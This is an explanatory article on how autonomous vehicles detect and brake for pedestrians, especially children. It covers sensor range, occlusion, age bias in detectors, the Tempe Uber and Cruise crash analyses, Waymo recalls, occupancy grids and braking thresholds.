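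A distant child may return too few lidar points for the software to keep the detection. If the pulses are also 0.2° apart horizontally and the child is 30 centimetres wide, about seven hit her at 60 metres. Autoware's default filter deletes objects with fewer than ten points, so it would remove her until the car was within about 50 metres. A car travelling at 40 mph could still stop in that distance, but a child behind a low wall or in a dark, poorly reflective coat would return fewer points. Burnett and colleagues found that a lidar rated to 120 metres was effective to about 80 metres for vehicles and 40 metres for pedestrians.

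*The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020) reports that on the Caltech benchmark, a standard set of street recordings, camera-based detectors of that time missed almost none of the nearest pedestrians but about 60% of the farthest, those under 30 pixels tall. Detectors have improved since then, but a child still has to be closer than an adult to appear equally tall in the image. With the camera above, an adult is 80 pixels tall at 36 metres, while a 1-metre child is that tall at 21 metres. At 40 mph, the car needs to have detected either one by 32 metres to stop in time.

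Burnett and colleagues doubled the range at which they could detect objects, from 50 to 100 metres, by adding a camera with a 16-millimetre lens to one with a 5-millimetre lens. The longer lens has a 30° field of view, compared with 80° for the shorter one, so it can't replace the shorter lens, which covers the kerb close to the car.

### Parked cars and the space beside the vehicle

A camera can't detect a child hidden behind a parked van, whatever its lens. When she comes into view, the car may be too close to stop but too far away to get past before she reaches its path. Suppose she appears 1 metre to the side of that path, walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. She reaches it in 0.63 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 8.4 metres. If the car is less than 8.4 metres away when she appears, its front passes before she arrives. If it is more than 19.5 metres away, it can stop. Between those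 distances, braking alone can't prevent a collision.

This stretch disappears only when the car can stop within the distance it would cover while the child walks to its path. For a sideways gap $y$ and a child moving at speed $u$, this requires

$$v \le 2a\left(\frac{y}{u} - t\right)$$

The table applies the formula with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s².

| Sideways gap | Highest speed, child walking at 1.6 m/s | Highest speed, child running at 2.8 m/s |
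|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 mph | none |
| 2 m | 23 mph | 7 mph |
| 3 m | 43 mph | 18 mph |

An extra metre of clearance from parked vehicles helps the car avoid a child more than any plausible improvement in the brakes. Graubohm and colleagues, who use a more detailed model with the same logic, cite earlier research that found keeping well away from parked vehicles to be the most important measure. They calculate a speed limit for streets where there is no room to do this.

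They then simulated how a car that kept to this limit would drive. On a street with a 50 km/h speed limit, assuming a walking child and their more cautious braking values, a car passing 1 metre from a large camper van had to start slowing 20 metres before the van and briefly drop below 1 m/s. On a narrow street with three camper vans and a gap of only 32.5 centimetres, following the same rule lengthened a 16.8-second trip to 29.1 seconds. Even so, the rule did not cover a running child or one who jumps out of a parked car.

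Graubohm and colleagues don't recommend that cars drive like this. They conclude that either cities must remove places right beside the lane where people can be hidden from view, or the public must accept that some of these collisions will happen, and that developers should not make this choice alone. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, has called it "too defensive" to plan for people who might sprint out at the limit of human speed. Both positions accept some risk, and they differ mainly on who should decide how much. The same question applies to the Santa Monica collision, because the child ran out between stopped vehicles.

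Sensor position makes some difference. Sensors at the front corners can see round a parked vehicle before the rest of the car draws level with it. A sensor on the roof can see over a low bonnet, but not over a camper van.

A roof sensor also has a blind zone around the car. Suppose the sensor sits 30 centimetres above a roof that is 1.6 metres high, and 90 centimetres in from the edge. The roof hides a 30-centimetre-tall cat within about 3.9 metres of the car's side, and a 90-centimetre-tall toddler within about 2.1 metres. Sensors lower on the body shrink this zone, but the space under the car usually stays out of view.

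On 27 October 2025 a Waymo robotaxi killed KitKat, a shop cat from San Francisco's Mission District. *The Death of KitKat*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, quotes Waymo's statement that the cat "darted under the vehicle as it began to pull away". The writer guesses that the car could not observe the space beneath it and had to infer from earlier sensor readings that nothing was there. Human drivers also kill cats when they pull away, and the city's animal-control service had collected the bodies of twelve other cats hit by cars in the preceding weeks.

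Still, a crawling toddler is about as low as a cat, and the guess fits more serious cases, such as the Zoox robotaxi that moved off beside a fallen e-scooter rider. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman about six metres because its software did not register that she was pinned underneath, even though its sensors could detect part of her legs. A tester can check for this failure by moving a dummy into a stationary car's blind zone and seeing whether the car stays put after the dummy drops out of view.

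Software can also create blind zones. At the 2019 competition, a dummy deer ran into the side of the student car. The backup obstacle detector had ignored all lidar points outside the car's lane or behind its front bumper, because the team had assumed moving obstacles would be in front of the car.

### Eight detectors compared on adults and children

*Bias behind the Wheel* (2025) is the most detailed public comparison of how often detectors miss children and adults who are in plain view. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) released an early version as *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, but the figures below come from the revised text. The researchers ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections, two taken by day, one by night and one a mix of both. Four of the detectors find many kinds of object, and four specialise in pedestrians.

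Two people labelled each pedestrian as an adult or a child by appearance, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. This produced 20,115 age labels, of which only 591 were for children. A pedestrian counted as detected if the software's box and the true box overlapped by more than half.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
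|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

The paper reports that the detectors' miss rate was, on average, 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The detectors missed children about 1.8 times as often as adults. Every detector missed children more often, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection.

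A detector can have a small gap between its miss rates for children and adults and still be unsafe for children. CSP has the smallest gap, but it misses half the children, while Faster R-CNN misses about a quarter. CSP looks fairer only because it also misses more than a third of the adults. Testers should therefore ask for the miss rate on children first and the gap second.

At night, the average miss rate for children rose from 41% to 63%, and the gap grew from 22.5 to 25.5 points. Judging from the percentages, only about 70 of the children appeared in night images, so these figures are rough. Faster R-CNN missed 34% of the children at night, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 45%.

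The results for rain are weaker still, because they seem to come from only twenty children. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which is what a sample of that size would give. The average age gap in miss rates hardly changed, at 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 without it. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias, since three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer showed a significant age gap in rain, but the significance probably disappeared because there were so few children.

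King's College London's press release for the study, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), put the gap for children at almost 20%, which matches the paper, and the gap for darker-skinned people at just over 7.5%. But *Unveiling the Blind Spots* and the later text both put the average difference by skin tone at only 0.44 points. The later text adds that this difference is not significant, and in its results the detectors missed lighter-skinned pedestrians slightly more often.

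### Age or image size

Li and colleagues think the detectors may miss children because children look small. They found that the children's boxes and the boxes of missed pedestrians were both at the smaller end of the range. This fits their explanation but does not test it, because they did not compare children with adults of the same height in the image. They repeated the analysis with random samples of the adults, down to a fifth of the original number, and the gap between adults and children remained. That check addresses the imbalance in numbers but not the difference in height, because randomly sampling the adults does not make them shorter on average.

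Size could account for much of the difference in how well detectors spot children and adults. A 1-metre child 20 metres from the camera appears as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult at 35 metres. If detectors do worse on adults at 35 metres than at 20, they will also do worse on children than on adults at 20 metres, even if age itself has no effect.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) tried to reduce the effect of size by testing detectors only on people who were near the camera and mostly in view. All 24 of the best detectors of the time missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. But the set contained only about 40 children, one person did all the labelling, and the pictures were not taken from cars. Size may still explain part of the difference, because children are shorter than adults even near the camera. Brandão suggests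 that detectors may also miss children because the training pictures contain few of them, and because children bend down, run and play more than adults do.

Posture can affect detection independently of size. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found that detectors miss people more often when their legs are together. It then repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall. All the differences between poses kept their direction, and most barely changed in magnitude. The study did not label age, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of children, but its method can be used to check whether a detection gap is due to size.

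The age gap probably has several causes, with size accounting for a large part and posture and clothing for some of the rest. A child who steps off the kerb is in the same danger whatever the cause, but the remedies differ. More pixels would help with size, while posture and clothing would need different training images.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Li and colleagues' age result in 2025 or 2026. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out that their study tested older kinds of detector, and uses newer ones based on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One obstacle to replication is a shortage of labels. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a study of cameras for traffic signals, looked for recordings that identify children, elderly people and wheelchair users, and found only one public collection with all three. But Li and colleagues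 have published their labels, so anyone could match the labelled children with adults who appear equally tall in the image and rerun the comparison without driving a car.

### From research detectors to robotaxis

Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, argued in the press release that commercial systems must have the same problem, because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source software. This may be true of some manufacturers, but the study tested none of their systems, and companies don't publish what software they use. Apart from Cruise's internal findings on children, there is little public evidence about how well deployed systems detect them.

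The gap is probably smaller in a robotaxi. The study gave each detector a single camera image at a time, while a robotaxi with lidar also measures distance and shape. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that detectors using lidar detected more pedestrians than camera-based ones, and that distance hurt their performance less. However, their performance depended more on the pedestrian's attributes than that of camera-based detectors, so lidar could still do worse on some kinds of people than on others.

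A robotaxi also gets many chances to detect a person because, as Brandão notes, it records them repeatedly as it approaches. But its misses are not independent, since the same child in the same coat against the same hedge tends to cause the same mistake. If they were independent, a detector that missed 26% of children in each image would miss only 1.8% three times in a row. The car also gets closer with each miss, so a system that eventually detects every child may still detect some of them 10 metres too late to stop.

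The 20-point gap is a good reason to demand separate results for children from any company that claims its cars detect pedestrians reliably. But it doesn't measure the share of children a robotaxi would fail to detect, let alone hit.

### How to run a fair comparison

A fair comparison pairs each child with an adult in the same light, on the same kind of street, with the same share of the body hidden and, as far as possible, the same posture and clothing. The tester should also match distance and height in the image, but can't match both when the child and adult are standing, because the shorter person appears shorter at the same distance from the same camera.

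The tester therefore needs two sets of pairs. Pairs at the same distance show whether a child is in more danger than an adult would be in the same spot. Pairs with the same height in the image, such as a child at 20 metres and an adult at 35, show whether anything besides size is making the child harder to detect. If the gap is large in the same-distance pairs and close to zero in the same-height pairs, size explains it. (With lidar, equal height in the image also means an equal number of rows, but the points are further apart on the more distant adult.)

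The tester should count each approach to one person as a single trial. Counting a hundred consecutive images of the same child as a hundred trials makes the results look far more certain than they are. An approach counts as a miss if the software has no stable track of the person when the car reaches its stopping distance. At 30 mph that is 20 or 27 metres, depending on the assumptions in the first table, so the report has to state which reaction time and deceleration it used. If the person first comes into view closer than that, the tester should count the approach separately, because no detector could have found them in time.

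The test has to use the same confidence threshold as the car. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, one version of the YOLOv12 detector missed 6% of pedestrians when the researchers kept every detection, and 62% when they kept only those with a confidence of at least 0.75. A developer can eliminate nearly all the misses by lowering the threshold for the test, but this adds false alarms, which the test doesn't count.

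Take a hypothetical test with 300 pairs at equal distance. The software is too late for 18 of the children (6%) and 6 of the adults (2%). In 15 pairs it is late only for the child, in 3 only for the adult, and in 3 for both. The gap is 4 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval, which for paired results depends on the pairs where the two outcomes differ, is

$$\frac{15-3}{300} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{15+3-\frac{(15-3)^2}{300}}}{300}$$

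or about 1.3 to 6.7 points. The software almost certainly does worse on children, but the test can't tell whether the difference is slight or serious. With 30 pairs and the same percentages, the interval would include zero, and a careless summary might report that there was no bias.

A test still needs a confidence interval when the software misses nobody. If the software detects 100 out of 100 children in time, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 approaches without a miss, and these should involve many different children and streets.

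## How the label given to an object decides whether the car brakes

A car that detects a child in time to stop will still hit her if its software doesn't apply the brakes. Whether the label affects braking depends largely on where she is.

| | In the car's lane | Beside the road |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Stop, or steer well clear | Slow down, leave more room, be ready to stop |
| Gnome | Stop, or steer round it | Drive on |

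The car should avoid both a child and a garden gnome in its lane, so confusing the two does little harm there, as long as the software treats every solid object ahead as an obstacle. The label matters more when the object is beside the road, because only the child might step into the lane. If the child is standing still, the software has little except the label to distinguish the child from a gnome and decide whether to be cautious.

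The label can still matter somewhat when the object is in the lane. A gnome stays where it is, so the car can pass it with a small margin, but a child may walk into the gap the car is steering for.

Recognising an object and responding to it are separate tasks, so software can label a child correctly and still let the car hit her, or brake for her without identifying what she is. Crash investigations and recall filings contain examples of both.

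### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a converted Volvo, approached at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the federal investigation, uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

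The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a "goal" typical of its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

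| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and continuing along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the left lane |
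| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No new label | The operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The software had never labelled her a pedestrian.

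Based on the recorded speeds, the car was nearly 110 metres from the point of impact when its radar first detected her. Under the quicker of the two sets of braking assumptions above, it needed about 38 metres to stop. It could therefore have stopped if it had begun to respond about two seconds before impact. By then, the software had been receiving detections of her for more than three seconds.

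At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, but the label had gone back to "other", so the software again treated her as stationary. It planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds that plan was impossible.

The software then classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

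The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. A robotaxi has no operator to take over, so someone testing one has to pay more attention to what the software did than the NTSB's ranking of causes might suggest.

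### How doubt about the label became a failure to brake

The changing labels were a sign that the software could not consistently classify the object. It had much better evidence that something was moving across the road, but it lost the evidence of movement because it discarded the object's tracking history every time the label changed.

If an object moves 1.4 metres in one second, a walking pace, software can calculate its speed and direction from the two positions. It can then predict whether the object will cross the car's lane, whatever the object is. With only the later position, the software can't calculate speed or direction and must assume how the object will move. Uber's software assumed that an unknown object would stand still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Neither assumption put the woman in the car's path, so neither triggered braking.

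This design choice turned uncertainty about a label into a failure to act. When Uber's software couldn't identify an object, it predicted a single, harmless path for it, when it should have responded with more caution or at least predicted a wider range of paths.

A correct label would have helped only if it had lasted. Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, it could use their observed speed to predict that they would cross. A single "pedestrian" label between two "other" labels would have changed little. A wrong label that lasted was no safer, because whenever the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane.

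The one-second delay left less time to brake, but removing it alone would not have saved her. Uber limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the delay began. The software was also designed not to brake hard just to soften a collision. If it could not avoid one within its limits, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

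A rough calculation, which ignores any delay in the brakes, shows the combined effect of these rules. If the car had braked within its limits as soon as the software registered the emergency, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With a limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 mph.

The Volvo's own driver assistance included automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

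In those simulations the Volvo system began to brake only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The car avoided her because braking delayed its arrival until she had walked clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic. Still, late braking can prevent a collision with someone who is crossing, even when the car has no room to stop.

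Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, but those trips either had not exposed the problem or had not led Uber to fix it. A tester could have found it much faster by checking what the software did when an object's label kept changing.

### What Uber changed

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes how Uber had changed its software when it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them to predict its path. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could not prevent a collision but could reduce its force, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³.

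Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's brake command should take priority.

The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. The car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

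This is encouraging, but it does not show that the new rule about tracking history worked. The September version included other changes. It also labelled her correctly early on, so the rerun did not test what happens when the label keeps changing, which is where the old software had failed. To test that, Uber would have had to force the wrong labels onto the same data and see whether the car still braked.

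Uber also told investigators that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. It was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence that false alarms wouldn't increase at 45 mph on a busier road.

### Recognising a child-sized dummy and still hitting it

In Tempe the software never found the right label, but a Cruise car reportedly hit a child-sized dummy at 28 mph during a test drive even though its software had recognised the dummy. The account comes from internal documents at Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, which summarises reporting by The Intercept. The documents also reportedly show that Cruise knew its cars had problems detecting children and kept them on the road.

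If this account is accurate, a better detector would have solved only one of the company's two problems. The account does not establish why the car hit the dummy. The software may have recognised the dummy too late, predicted that it would stay out of the way, or miscalculated the gap as the car went past.

Knowing how far away the dummy was when the software recognised it would help locate the fault. At 28 mph a car needs about 17 to 25 metres to stop, depending on the braking assumptions. If the software had a stable "pedestrian" label at 40 metres, the fault lay in prediction, planning or braking. If the label first appeared at 10 metres, recognition came too late to prevent the collision, even though it would be accurate to report that the car had recognised the dummy.

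NHTSA also opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians in the road, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. A car can label every object correctly and still drive without appropriate caution.

### The collision that Cruise's software misread

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and included a redacted version of Exponent's analysis in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

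The robotaxi's software had labelled and tracked the woman correctly well before the Nissan hit her. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it planned only for the possibility that one of them would enter the robotaxi's path, and did not account for where a collision might throw her.

After the first impact, the robotaxi labeled the pedestrian correctly only some of the time, and last did so about 0.3 seconds before reaching her. At 0.25 seconds, it began to brake and steer because it had detected "occupied space" ahead. A car should respond to an obstacle in its lane even when it can no longer identify it, as this one did.

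The car braked too late to make much difference, slowing only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her. Exponent calculated that to avoid her, the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, about when she landed in the lane. It also calculated that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with NHTSA, states that the car "braked aggressively", which could easily give readers the false impression that it slowed substantially before contact.

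The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the software chose a response based partly on which side of the car had been hit, which it worked out from the object's last tracked position. Just before contact, the lidar sensors that supplied this position had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and responded by pulling over, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

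The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software did not classify this as a place to stop. The car drove on at up to 7.7 mph. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

Exponent concluded that the unstable label had not contributed to the dragging. When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated every object as a pedestrian unless it was a motor vehicle or something similarly large. It therefore applied the same caution to an unknown object as to a person, whereas Uber's rule was that an unknown object would stay still and could be ignored unless it was in the way.

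Cruise's rule is better for a child whom the software might mislabel, but it didn't help here because the software misjudged the woman's position. The recall covered 950 driverless systems. According to the filing, the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Cruise reported that the car would have stayed still with its updated software. A small child who has been knocked over is also low on the ground, so tests should include a child-sized dummy lying in front of the bumper.

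### A pole with a low damage score

Properties other than the label can also affect whether the car brakes, as the "damage score" did in Waymo's utility pole crash. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, a collision could occur only if four conditions all held: the damage score was low, the map was missing the road edge, the car's intended path ran into the pole, and there was no other object nearby that the car would avoid.

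By that account, either a bin next to the pole or a more complete map might have prevented the crash. Waymo changed both the software and the map for all 672 affected vehicles. Changing both makes sense when several weaknesses have to combine to cause a crash, but it makes it harder to tell how much each change contributed.

The filing does not explain how the software calculates a damage score. If the score comes from the label, a child labelled as an ornament may get an ornament's low score. If it comes from size, shape or material, the software might label an object correctly and still give it the wrong score, and a tester who checks only the labels would miss the error.

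*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, asks how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the fault appeared only when the car pulled over towards a pole. This is a guess, but it fits the four conditions. A test that only drives the car straight past a gnome on the verge would miss the same kind of fault, so the tester should also have the car pull over beside it.

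### Finding obstacles without naming them

Label-free obstacle detection aims to find which parts of the road are free to drive through without first identifying what fills the rest. Examples include the "occupied space" that made Cruise's car brake and the unlabelled obstacle points that Autoware sends to its planning software.

The classic method is the occupancy grid, which robotics researchers developed in the 1980s. The software divides the area around the car into small cells, for example squares 20 centimetres wide, and stores the probability that each cell contains something. A cell starts at 50% if nothing is known about it.

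Each lidar pulse then provides evidence that the cell where it struck something is occupied and that the cells it passed through are free. It gives no information about the cells behind the object, so these stay unknown. The software must also remove the points that come from the road surface, or it would treat the road as an obstacle.

It combines successive readings by multiplying odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

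Here $p$ is the probability that the cell is occupied given only the latest reading, and the odds are the probability that the cell is occupied divided by the probability that it is free. Suppose $p$ is 70% for a hit. The combined probability that the cell is occupied then rises from 50% to 70% after one hit, 84% after two and 93% after three. If the next pulse passes through the cell and $p$ for that reading is 40%, the combined probability falls to 89%.

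Finally, the software checks the cells the car would pass through on its planned path. If the probability that any of them is occupied is above a set threshold, the car has to slow down, stop or choose another path, and no step in the process involves deciding whether the object is a gnome.

The formula assumes that the errors in successive readings are independent. But spray from a lorry can return pulses from roughly the same place several times in a row, and the grid may then give a probability close to 1 for an obstacle that the car could drive through. A grid can also miss thin or low objects. If lidar rows are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, a horizontal chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two of them. A filter that removes readings from the road surface may also remove some of the readings from a crawling toddler.

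An occupancy network does the same job with a trained neural network, and can work from camera images alone. It extracts visual features from each image, then uses the cameras' known positions and angles to place these features in a shared three-dimensional grid, made of small cubes instead of flat squares. It usually combines them with features from the preceding moments. The network then estimates the probability that each cube is occupied. Some networks also estimate how fast the contents are moving, and some assign them a category.

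Developers can train such a network on lidar scans, which show the cubes that were occupied. Nobody has to name every object, so a costume or a strange statue can contribute to training even if it fits no category. But because the network learns from examples, it may underestimate the size of an object unlike any in its training data, or miss it entirely. A lidar grid depends less on training data, but it needs enough laser points.

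### Whether this makes labels secondary

The case for relying on occupied space is strongest in the car's own lane. A detector with a fixed set of labels can mistake a crouching child for a traffic cone, but both are solid objects that the car must not hit. If the planning software responds to the space the child fills, the car brakes the same way whether the label is wrong, missing or repeatedly changing. Developers also don't have to anticipate every object that might end up on a road.

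The Tempe crash shows that software that tracks only which space is occupied now can leave a car too little room to stop. Uber's software handled "other" objects much like a plain occupancy grid would. It recorded where the object was, treated it as stationary, and reacted only if it was in the car's way. The woman was first partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away and needed 38 metres to stop.

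Software that also estimates the speed of whatever fills each cell could have predicted the woman's path across the road without deciding whether she was a pedestrian, a bicycle or something else. For objects that are already moving, such software can do much of what Uber's software needed labels to do.

The child in the red hat, standing still on the kerb, is a harder case. The grid cells she fills, like a gnome's, are occupied, motionless and outside the car's lane, so the software can treat the two differently only if it distinguishes people from objects in some way. A network could make this distinction without a "pedestrian" label, by learning that figures with certain features sometimes start to walk.

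Even a moving object's speed is sometimes a poor guide to where it will go. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a pickup truck being towed backwards through Phoenix at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. One Waymo hit the truck, and another did the same several minutes later. The filing attributes the defect to software that may have wrongly predicted the motion of vehicles towed this way. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

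Cruise had a similar problem with a bus in San Francisco in March 2023. The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash* quotes the company, which blamed the crash on the prediction of "the unique movements of articulated vehicles". The front and rear halves of such a bus move differently, so software has to account for the joint. In both cases, finding a large, solid object on the road was not enough to predict its path.

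Labels also help the software set priorities. Steam, spray, blowing leaves and plastic bags can all register as occupied space, and braking hard for each of them would risk the rear-end collisions that Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns about. The damage score in the utility pole case may have been an attempt to deal with the same problem, but the software ranked a dangerous object too low.

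So label-free detection can replace labels for most of the entries in the left-hand column of the table at the start of this section, but for only some of those in the right-hand column. Labels and label-free detection also work well together if a label can make the car less cautious only when the software is confident that the label is correct. The car would then slow for any upright, child-sized object at the kerb unless it had good evidence that the object was not a person. How good the evidence must be depends on the braking threshold and on how many bins and gnomes the car passes in a day.

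### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Recent recall filings give few details about labels. Waymo's 2025 filing with NHTSA on collisions with chains and gates leaves unclear whether detection or response was at fault. The filing dates the last collision to 11 December 2024, when Waymo was still installing the software that became the remedy. None of the collisions caused an injury.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus but could then drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. These vehicles had evidently registered some reason to stop, but they lacked a rule, or a stable enough reading of the scene, to keep them there until the children had crossed.

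The repair may not have worked. The Machine Record's incident registry entry *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency began examining the repair on 6 November 2026. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the corrected software. Waymo's recall filing had reported no collisions.

At the end of November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) described two more recalls, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. In the first, cars failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, which resembles the school bus fault. In the second, Waymos entered closed freeway lanes in eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now because of the second problem. This protects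 people whether the cars fail to recognise a closed lane or fail to respond to it correctly, but outsiders can't tell from it which fault is responsible.

An occupied-space map would not have solved the school bus or police problems. The stop arm and the officer's hand may be well outside the car's path, and they matter because of what they mean.

### Finding out how much depends on the label

The public record seldom separates recognition from response, so a tester has to separate them. The most direct way is to record the car approaching a child-sized dummy, then rerun the recording through the car's software with only the label changed. This requires the developer's help, because outsiders can't normally change a label inside the system. The tester should do this once with the dummy in the lane and once with it on the kerb.

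If an object is in the lane, changing its label from "pedestrian" to "other" should not make the car brake later. If it does, the car's safety depends unnecessarily on the label. If the object is on the kerb, the change may well make the car less cautious, and the difference in speed shows how much faster the car would pass a child it failed to recognise. If the car passes at full speed under either label, better recognition will not help until the developer changes how the car responds to pedestrians there.

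A third run should switch the label every few tenths of a second, as happened in Tempe, while the dummy moves towards the lane. The predicted path should stay roughly the same through every change. The tester also needs the values of any other property that affects braking, such as a damage score, and the developer's rule for objects the software can't identify. If a recording ends before the car would have reached the dummy, or if braking earlier would have changed what the sensors recorded, the tester has to repeat the run in simulation or on a track.

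## How sure the car must be before it brakes

Developers have to set the braking threshold below certainty, because a car that braked only when it was certain would eventually hit a child. They also have to set it high enough that the car doesn't slow for every upright, child-sized object at the kerb, since many of these are bins or gnomes. The right threshold depends mainly on how bad it would be to hit a child and how bad it is to brake for nothing.

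### Harm against cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the object is a child, $q$ the probability that she enters the car's path, $H$ the harm of hitting her and $B$ the cost of braking, which includes the delay, the jolt to passengers and the small chance that someone runs into the back of the car. If the car drives on, the expected harm is $p \times q \times H$. If it brakes in time, it avoids that harm and pays $B$. It should therefore brake when

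$$p \times q \times H > B$$

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) derives nearly the same rule for collisions between vehicles. In its version, an alarm does harm only if it is false, so the threshold for the probability of a collision is $B/(H+B)$ instead of $B/H$. If a missed collision is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the thresholds are 9.1% and 10%, respectively. The difference is negligible for much larger ratios.

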